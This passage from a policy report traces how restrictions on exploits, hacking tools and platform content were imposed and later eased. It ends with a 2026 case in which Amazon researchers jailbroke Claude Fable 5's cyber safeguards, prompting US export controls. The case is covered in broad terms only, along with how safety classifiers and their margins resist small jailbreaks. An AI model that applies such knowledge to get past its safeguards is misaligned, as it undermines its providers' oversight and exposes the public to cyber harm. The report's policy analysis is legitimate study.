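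The effect of the removal is unclear. Jang claimed he had deliberately broken the code, according to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021), but other researchers got it to work after some adjustments. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reports that copies remained on the rival service GitLab. The advanced groups already had their own exploits. The removal could still have delayed less skilled criminals, and even a few days' delay would have mattered while administrators were patching.

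The harm to defenders is just as uncertain. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* claims that the removal stopped security people from analysing the exploit and working out how to detect it. Tenable sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in such code being public. The claim is also too strong, because the copy on GitLab was as available to defenders as to attackers.

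At the end of April GitHub proposed new wording and asked for comments. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Hanley (2021), the company's security chief, wrote that GitHub wanted to separate actively harmful content from code hosted for research. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates* reported that security researchers disliked the draft. GitHub changed it and published the final version on 4 June, less than three months after the removal.

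In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use code and says it will assume good intentions. It admits that its earlier language was broad enough to seem hostile to such projects, and it gives users a right of appeal.

GitHub kept some power to remove exploits. Its rule still forbids using the site to directly support an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, for example by delivering malware or controlling infected machines. If a dual-use project is very widely abused, GitHub may restrict a specific copy to disrupt an attack that distributes the project through the site. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the code, and removes the code only as a last resort. Restrictions should be temporary where feasible and should not aim to remove every copy. The rule is stricter for npm, GitHub's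 registry of JavaScript packages, which the company regards as a place for installing code, not for research.

Under this wording, the March removal looks harder to justify. Attackers were exploiting Exchange on a huge scale, but there is no sign that they were using Jang's page. Of the five cases, this is therefore the clearest example of a company tightening during an incident and then writing a more permissive rule. The Daily Swig's *Coding platforms explicitly permits proof of concept exploits* reports one privacy expert's view that the revision was meant to clarify existing policy. If so, GitHub loosened its rule less than the new text suggests.

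Unlike the Syrian activists, GitHub's critics included many of its regular users, could edit the proposed text on GitHub itself, and could take their projects to a competitor. These advantages made them similar to the organised AIDS patients who pushed the FDA to approve drugs faster.

### Meta's retreat

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules on a much larger scale. On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would remove less content. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025), he complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, much of it for political reasons.

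The timing suggests Meta was responding to the change of government, but it also had a problem with accuracy. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that 10% to 20% of these removals might be mistakes.

As part of the change, Meta raised its threshold for enforcement. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence level others needed to remove content, and began waiting for a user's complaint before acting on less serious violations. It reports that mistakes in the US fell by half in one quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% by the summer.

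Meta also tracks prevalence, its estimate of how much content that breaks its rules is on its platforms. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and Meta attributed this partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times its level before the change. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in late 2025 mostly to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. Both explanations are plausible, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from the loosening.

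SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that Meta's new rules also changed what its reports count as a violation. An insult that Meta no longer treats as hate speech doesn't add to the reported prevalence of hate speech, even if it stays online. This makes it hard to interpret the figure in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in early 2025, the fewest since 2018. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned of a much worse outcome, in which enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including incitement to violence.

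The loosening had lasted at least 18 months by mid-2026, so platforms can relax rules they tightened under political pressure when that pressure reverses. But Meta kept proactive enforcement for terrorism, child exploitation and other severe or illegal material. AI providers rank help with cyberattacks among their most serious risks, so if they followed Meta's example, they might relax their rules on rude jokes long before their rules on exploits.

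### From removed videos to refused prompts

Platforms, like AI providers, rely on classifiers that make mistakes. YouTube could reverse its mistake about Kinzie's channel far more easily than the rule behind it, because restoring the videos needed only an apology, while dropping the rule would have exposed YouTube to blame for the next criminal who learned from a tutorial. An AI provider could likewise readily correct false refusals while keeping the blocks its policy requires.

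A person refused by one AI model can also try another, just as users went elsewhere when platforms tightened their rules. Commercial sex moved from Craigslist to Backpage and then overseas, and Jang's exploit survived on GitLab. Refusal does have one advantage over removal, because a model that refuses produces nothing to copy, whereas GitHub could delete Jang's code only after others had copied it.

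AI refusals are harder to study than video removals. A removed video usually leaves a broken link and an uploader who knows what it showed, and the Syrian Archive could count its losses because it had saved copies. A refused prompt is normally known only to the user and the provider, and there is no copy of the missing answer. Some removed videos are also hard to trace. Human Rights Watch notes that YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, about half of them before any user had watched them. Investigators had no way of knowing that the unwatched videos had existed.

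Even on platforms, appeals reveal only some of the mistaken removals. In the same three months, Facebook restored 22,900 pieces of content it had removed as terrorist propaganda after users appealed, and 199,200 without any appeal, so appeals accounted for only about a tenth of the items it put back. Appeals would probably reveal even less about AI refusals, since someone who gets an unhelpful answer can rephrase the question and move on.

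Late corrections also help less with AI refusals than with video removals. A war-crimes video that YouTube restores after two years can still help convict someone, but an answer about malware is of little use to a hospital once the attack is over. However, the hospital's responder can often find the answer elsewhere, while an airstrike can't be filmed again.

Meta now publishes its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, and AI providers could publish a similar measure. Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, which matters because there can be many mistakes even when precision is high. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that the estimate for Facebook was more than 36.5 million in the third quarter of 2025.

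An AI provider's precision on security requests could look very low by comparison. In the earlier hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, precision would be 29% at the first threshold and 11% at the lower one, mainly because so few of the requests were harmful. To interpret a real precision figure, readers would also need to know how common attackers were and how many the classifier missed.

Outsiders can test AI models in a way they couldn't test YouTube. They can write a set of legitimate security requests, send it to several models and count the refusals, then repeat the test after an incident. This can detect tightening that a provider never announced, but it can't show how often real defenders send those requests or what they lose when a model refuses.

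## What happened when governments restricted hacking tools?

GitHub rewrote its rule on exploits in less than three months. Governments have taken years or decades to correct their restrictions on hacking tools, and some still haven't. These restrictions include export controls, which require a licence to send a tool or the knowledge behind it abroad, and criminal laws, which punish people for making tools or for entering a computer without permission. The US government applied an export-control order to AI models in June 2026, so the older controls are a close precedent. Government restrictions are also easier to study than a company's safeguards because laws have dates and published texts.

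### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States classed it as a munition and required a licence to export strong encryption. The policy was meant to keep foreign communications readable for US intelligence agencies, and no incident prompted it. But by the 1990s, ordinary software needed encryption too, for example to protect card numbers sent over the web.

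The strength of encryption depends partly on key length. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s the US government made it fairly easy to export products with 40-bit keys, and Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find one such key, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

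President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export list in 1996. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000, a Commerce Department rule let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

Software companies had pressed for the change because foreign rivals were already selling strong encryption. Members of Congress had introduced bills to relax the controls, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had challenged the controls in court as a limit on free speech. An appeals panel ruled for him in May 1999, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. Which pressure mattered most is unclear, but the companies had money at stake and could show that the controls no longer kept foreigners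 from getting strong encryption.

Many servers still supported the weak export encryption 15 years after the government had relaxed the controls. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who could intercept a connection could trick both ends into using it, and that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

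### Germany's "hacker paragraph"

In 2007 Germany made it a crime to produce or share certain hacking tools. The law, Section 202c of the criminal code, followed a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime and a related EU decision, not a particular attack. The *Positionspapier* (2024) of the Partei des Fortschritts, a small political party, quotes the law, which covers computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit illegal data access or interception. Anyone who makes, obtains or distributes such a program to prepare one of these crimes faces up to two years in prison. The maximum was one year until parliament doubled it in 2015.

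The treaty explicitly does not require countries to punish people who make or share tools for authorised testing. Germany left that clarification out of section 202c, and a program's purpose was unclear. A password cracker can help an intruder get into an account or an administrator find weak passwords. The lawyer Alexander Roßnagel objected at the time that the law punished people for having a "digital lockpick set" needed to test security (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*).

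Some developers acted before a court had settled the question. Michael Rossberg, who led work on KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, left the project in July 2007, citing the new law, and Geoffrey Kruse took over. The security group Phenoelit moved its tools to a site abroad, and Stefan Esser, a specialist in the programming language PHP, removed exploits from his website. These were losses for toolmakers in Germany, but users could still get much of the software elsewhere.

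Prosecutors were less eager to use the law than its critics had feared. The magazine TecChannel tested the law by reporting the BSI, the government's own IT security agency, for linking to a password cracker. Prosecutors declined to pursue the case.

The Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the law in May 2009, when it rejected complaints from a security company's manager, a university teacher and a computer user. *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (Bitkom, 2025), by Germany's digital industry association, quotes the court's finding that section 202c covers only programs whose purpose is to commit the crime. The developer had to have written or modified the program with that intention, and the intention had to show outwardly. A program's suitability for crime wasn't enough. Ordinary dual-use tools therefore fell outside the law, as did defenders who obtained real malware for testing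 with no intention of preparing a crime.

The complainants technically lost, but the ruling interpreted the law in a way that protected most of what they did. The wording of the law stayed the same, so developers still have to know the ruling to know what is allowed.

Later reform efforts have focused on section 202a, which punishes unauthorised access to protected data. In November 2024 the Justice Ministry published a draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024), which warned that criminal law must not deter acts that benefit society. The draft would have exempted people who gained access to find and report a flaw, while raising the penalties for serious cases. Kipker pointed out in *The new cybercriminal law* that the draft would not have changed section 202c.

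The governing coalition collapsed that month, and the draft never became law. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its coalition agreement, but in June 2026 Bitkom was still asking the government to take up the reform, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts*, 2025). Two months later, Petersen and colleagues, writing for Germany's association of computer scientists, called for prosecutors to be required to prove intent to cause harm and for section 202c to be amended or abolished.

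Companies have reason to be wary of an exemption for hackers with good intentions. Petersen and colleagues quote Patrick Schönowski of the Deutscher Mittelstandsbund, a small-business association, who fears that uninvited hackers could alter data or make it public. Courts would also face the same problem as AI providers reading a prompt, since a criminal can claim to be doing research. But courts can at least look at what the person did next, such as reporting the flaw or selling the data.

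### Controls on "intrusion software"

The next major restriction followed a series of scandals. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, protesters in Egypt found an offer to sell FinFisher, spyware made by a British-German company, in the offices of the security police. Journalists found that a French company had supplied surveillance equipment to Libya. In 2012, researchers linked spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team to attacks on activists in Morocco and the United Arab Emirates.

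In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software". The group's decisions take legal effect only when each member puts them into its own law. The EU did so at the end of 2014.

The definition required intrusion software to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software also had to extract or change data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. This describes FinFisher, but also almost any serious exploit, including one a researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real.

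The controls covered the systems and software used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters wanted to restrict a spyware company's control panel and know-how without treating a victim's infected phone as a controlled export. But penetration-testing products also create and deliver exploits, and a researcher who explains to a foreign software company how an exploit works may be sharing the technology to develop one.

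The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. It had no general exemption for security research, and licences for products with previously unknown exploits would have been denied by default. Because US export law exempts published information, a researcher might have needed a licence to warn a foreign company privately but not to publish the same details. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export.

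The department received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The department didn't put the draft into force, and in early 2016, after Congress also applied pressure, the US government agreed to renegotiate the international text. It added security specialists to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's programme of rewards for reporting flaws.

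The Wassenaar members amended the controls in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) and cyber incident response (sharing necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it). They also narrowed the software control to products for "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted certain software updates. Penetration-testing tools could still need a licence.

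The United States finally adopted its own controls in October 2021, and they took effect the following March. A licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets exporters send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes many government customers in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters also can't use it when they have reason to know that the customer will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The rule therefore depends much more on who will use a tool, and for what, than the 2015 draft did.

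The controls reached some of their intended targets. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence that had let Hacking Team sell to many countries, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales outside the EU. But how well licensing works depends on the government that runs it. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed NSO Group's exports of Pegasus spyware, and several customers used it against journalists and activists.

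### The UK's missing defence

Britain's law also began with an incident. In the mid-1980s the journalists Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prestel, British Telecom's online service, and reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Higher courts overturned their convictions under a forgery law. Parliament then passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which makes unauthorised access a crime. Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges to rewrite Computer Misuse Act* likewise traces the law to the attack on BT's systems.

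The Act has no defence for someone who breaks in to protect the public. In 2006 parliament added section 3A, which makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses, so in practice much depends on their discretion.

The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition with support from the security industry, has sought a statutory defence since 2020. The government announced a review in May 2021. Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, later recommended a public-interest defence, according to the parliamentary debate *New Clause 52* on TheyWorkForYou. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards.

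Parliament has still not passed one. In February 2026, MPs debated two proposals to require a review of the Act, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. The sponsors withdrew both proposals after ministers gave assurances, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May, the government announced that it would change the Act through a National Security Bill.

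The planned defence may be very narrow. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (The Record) reports, from people briefed on the plans, that it would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without checking whether it was real. They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people have this accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, and officials reportedly fear that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover.

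The same reform would give police a new power, Cybercrime Risk Orders, to restrict what suspects may do before they are charged. Paul Foster, head of the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, said the orders would have helped with the 2024 attack on Transport for London, which cost an estimated £39 million in damage and lost income. He expects them in late 2027 or early 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). Germany's 2024 draft also paired relief for researchers with tougher penalties. A government can offer both to avoid looking soft on hackers, so a correction may come with new restrictions.

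### Relief without changing the law

The United States has relied more on prosecutors' discretion. Its main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, built on a 1984 law. Congress passed that earlier law soon after a group of young hackers known as the 414s broke into dozens of systems, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. For decades, researchers complained that the Act's phrase "without authorization" was unclear.

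In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had misused a database he was allowed to search. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security, which excludes finding flaws in order to extort the owner.

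This protection is quite broad, but a later administration can withdraw it without Congress's approval. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or a state from prosecuting one.

Other countries protect security researchers by law. Petersen and colleagues count seven European states that explicitly allow ethical hacking and two more that don't prosecute it under certain conditions. Poland exempts people who act only to secure systems, and since 2017 the exemption has covered its 2004 ban on hacking tools. Belgium requires researchers to report promptly to its national cybersecurity centre, intend no harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate. Portugal adopted similar conditions in December 2025, including that researchers must not act for money, which could exclude people who hunt flaws for rewards.

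### How long did corrections take?

The table counts a correction from the year when defenders got substantial relief, even if part of the restriction stayed.

| Restriction | Did it follow an incident? | Correction | Time taken | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption export controls, Cold War | No | 2000, strong retail products allowed | Decades | Software companies, with pressure from courts and Congress |
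| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | Partly, the 414s break-ins | 2022, prosecution policy | 36 years | Researchers and their lawyers, after a Supreme Court ruling |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, 1990 | Yes, the Prestel break-in | None by mid-2026 | 36 years so far | An industry campaign has won a promise |
| German section 202c, 2007 | No | 2009, court's narrow reading; text unchanged | 2 years for the reading | Three complainants |
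| Wassenaar control on intrusion software, 2013 | Yes, spyware sales | 2017, exemptions | 4 years | Technology companies and researchers, through the US government |

These few cases don't suggest that restrictions are harder to undo when an incident caused them. The Wassenaar control followed a scandal and got its exemptions in four years, while the encryption controls, which didn't follow one, lasted for decades. How quickly a restriction is eased seems to depend more on who objects and whether they have somewhere to take the complaint. Large companies could argue about the Wassenaar text in a formal consultation and German complainants could go to a constitutional court, but British researchers have had to wait for parliamentary time.

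None of the corrections fully restored the earlier position, and they shouldn't have if the original law dealt with a real problem. In July 2026, two young men each received five and a half years in prison for the attack on Transport for London, under the Act that the CyberUp campaign wants to amend. CyberUp accepts that unauthorised access should remain a crime.

### Were defenders harmed?

Researchers and security companies often say that these laws have a chilling effect, deterring people from lawful or useful work. The evidence ranges from court records to opinion surveys, and much of it comes from people who want the laws changed.

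Some of the losses are well documented. In 2005 a British court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for running two simple tests on a tsunami appeal's website after he donated there and worried that it was fake. The court fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. In 2021 Hendrik Heinle, a programmer in Germany, found that software from the company Modern Solution exposed the data of about 700,000 shoppers. Police searched his home, and in January 2024 a court fined him €3,000. The password he used had been readable in the software, but a higher court had already ruled that the data still counted as specially protected.

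Petersen and colleagues at one point place Heinle's conviction under section 202c, the ban on tools, but it was for access under section 202a, as they indicate elsewhere. Both of these convictions punished someone for entering a system, so they provide little evidence about the harm done by restricting tools.

The clearest losses from restricting tools came from people who withdrew before anyone prosecuted them, as Rossberg did. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the Wassenaar controls was difficult to comply with. Researchers were to demonstrate flaws at the contest so that manufacturers could fix them. A US copyright law that restricts tools for breaking digital locks had a similar effect. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on music-protection technology after a letter from the recording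 industry, and presented it four months later.

Unclear rules made these losses worse. The German court later decided that the law had never covered ordinary dual-use tools, so some developers had, as a precaution, given up more than it required.

Legal threats can also stop people from reporting security flaws. In 2021, Germany's Christian Democratic Union filed a criminal complaint after the researcher Lilith Wittmann reported that its campaign app exposed personal data. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, responded that it would no longer report flaws to the party. The party apologised and prosecutors dropped the case.

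The evidence on how often such deterrence happens is much weaker. In 2020, the CyberUp campaign found that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. The concern is widespread, but people who worry may still work as before, and the campaign had an interest in a high figure. The same caveats apply to CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026), in which Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group warns that routine investigations can put defenders at legal risk.

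The Record reports a more concrete effect, with some British companies routing sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, but this claim also comes from industry bodies, which give no numbers. These bodies name Germany as one of the countries with less restrictive rules, but Petersen and colleagues say German law prevents outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly, and point to Poland, Portugal and Belgium as models. Campaigners in each country have reason to present their own law as unusually bad.

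The effects of requiring permission to test are better measured. Petersen and colleagues cite 2017 research in which more than half of the product makers contacted about testing didn't reply. When an independent researcher in the EU tried something similar, 15% answered, sometimes after months, and only about 13% of those asked allowed testing without restrictive conditions. A law that permits testing only with the owner's consent can therefore block a lot of work even if nobody is prosecuted. However, some owners may have had good reasons to refuse, and the figures don't show how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

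## What did the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 change?

The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, when officials learned of a way past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, though it had kept strong encryption under export control for decades. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic. Officials mostly spoke to reporters anonymously, and the Amazon research that set off the dispute is not public.

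### A cautious launch

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders of important software. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

The model's abilities gave Anthropic good reason to be careful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

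Fable 5's cyber safeguards used a detector to screen all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious went to a separate language model, which helped determine whether to block it. Anthropic meant these safeguards to stop dual-use work as well as obvious attacks. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8 for cyber tasks and directed professionals with dual-use work to Opus 4.8 and its verification programme.

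Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It wanted to release the model quickly and promised to reduce false positives afterwards. An executive told Fortune (2026) much the same. The company also began keeping business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to study attacks, so the stricter safeguards left some users with less privacy as well as fewer answers.

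The classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) reports that many security researchers found that Fable 5 stopped essentially any prompt about cybersecurity. There is no count of these complaints. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that many users found the safeguards too broad, but Anthropic had a reason to stress these complaints because it was trying to convince the government that the safeguards were strong.

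### From Amazon's report to the export order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers were testing Fable 5 in the week of the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic when it found a jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.

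Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the approach look more deliberate. It reports that Amazon called officials to share its findings and that at least five other companies also called. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

The two sides disagree about what Amazon found. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, all minor and already known, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies heavily on officials, describes a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

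Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, believes she is the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the website of her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws and that the model did ordinary defensive work. Moussouris is well qualified to judge and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose to show her the paper.

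Accounts of 12 June also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had not refused to fix anything. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both sides agree that Anthropic told officials the jailbreak wasn't serious.

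The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In a letter quoted by News Times (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or providing it to any foreign person. As with the controls on intrusion software, giving access to a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

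Officials were worried about more than the jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a risk that foreign militaries would get hold of the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that someone in China already had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos access. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

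A stricter classifier on Fable 5 does not change who has access to Mythos. If access was the main concern, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to act more than a reason. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic earlier over the Pentagon's use of the company's models. The order's legal basis was a power from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Dawn that the department had never used this power before, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

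### The security experts' letter

On 14 June a group of security executives and practitioners published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 signatories, and SC Media soon reported more than 100. The signatories asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. Not all of them opposed regulation. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies.

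The signatories argued that the two models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also review code for security problems. Their claim is plausible for the flaws in Amazon's report but much harder to accept for building exploits, where Mythos 5 was far ahead in Anthropic's own tests. On ExploitBench, which divides an exploit into 16 measurable steps, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps and GPT-5.5 34%.

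Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore good evidence that experienced defenders wanted the models back, but weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and didn't sign, thought the government's reaction suggested worries about jailbreaks were real, though he too opposed cutting off access.

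Security experts protested the suspension even though Fable 5 had refused many of their requests. Fable 5 had been passing those requests to Opus 4.8, which they could still use during the suspension, but they lost Fable 5's help with the work it did allow, such as fixing ordinary bugs. Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5's help with the security work that Fable 5 refused.

### How the models came back

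Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think are impossible at present.

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. Officials could approve its users by name, which they couldn't do for a public product.

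On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. He wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to deal with the risks, according to Frenkel and Swanson. DW reports that before the decision, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose restrictions. Fable 5 returned the next day.

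None of these commitments, as reported, requires Anthropic to keep a particular classifier. But if Anthropic loosened its safeguards and then suffered another embarrassing jailbreak, it would risk having its newest product suspended again. That risk could discourage loosening about as well as a promise would, and it recurs with every new jailbreak.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats these claims. The classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, so outsiders can't weigh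 these extra flags against the benefit.

The benefit looks small for the flaws Amazon used. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which can do both unless its own safeguards block the request.

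The government has a reasonable argument. Tests on known and planted flaws can show that a bypass works, but not how much it lets the model do. If the same technique could make Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can find, it would not be reassuring that weaker models can find the easy ones. Officials told Axios that Mythos was a greater threat than other companies' models because of its abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A test on much harder flaws would be more convincing.

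Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that another part of the same department had just pressed Anthropic to change.

### What the safety margin is for

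Besides catching more harmful requests, the safety margin is also meant to protect against small jailbreaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, that the really harmful ones score 0.8 or more, and that a jailbreak disguises requests well enough to lower their scores by 0.2. If the classifier blocks only scores of 0.8 and above, a harmful request that should score 0.9 now scores 0.7 and gets through. If it blocks scores of 0.5 and above, it still stops that request. The jailbreak then helps only with requests that should score between 0.5 and 0.7, which are probably harmless.

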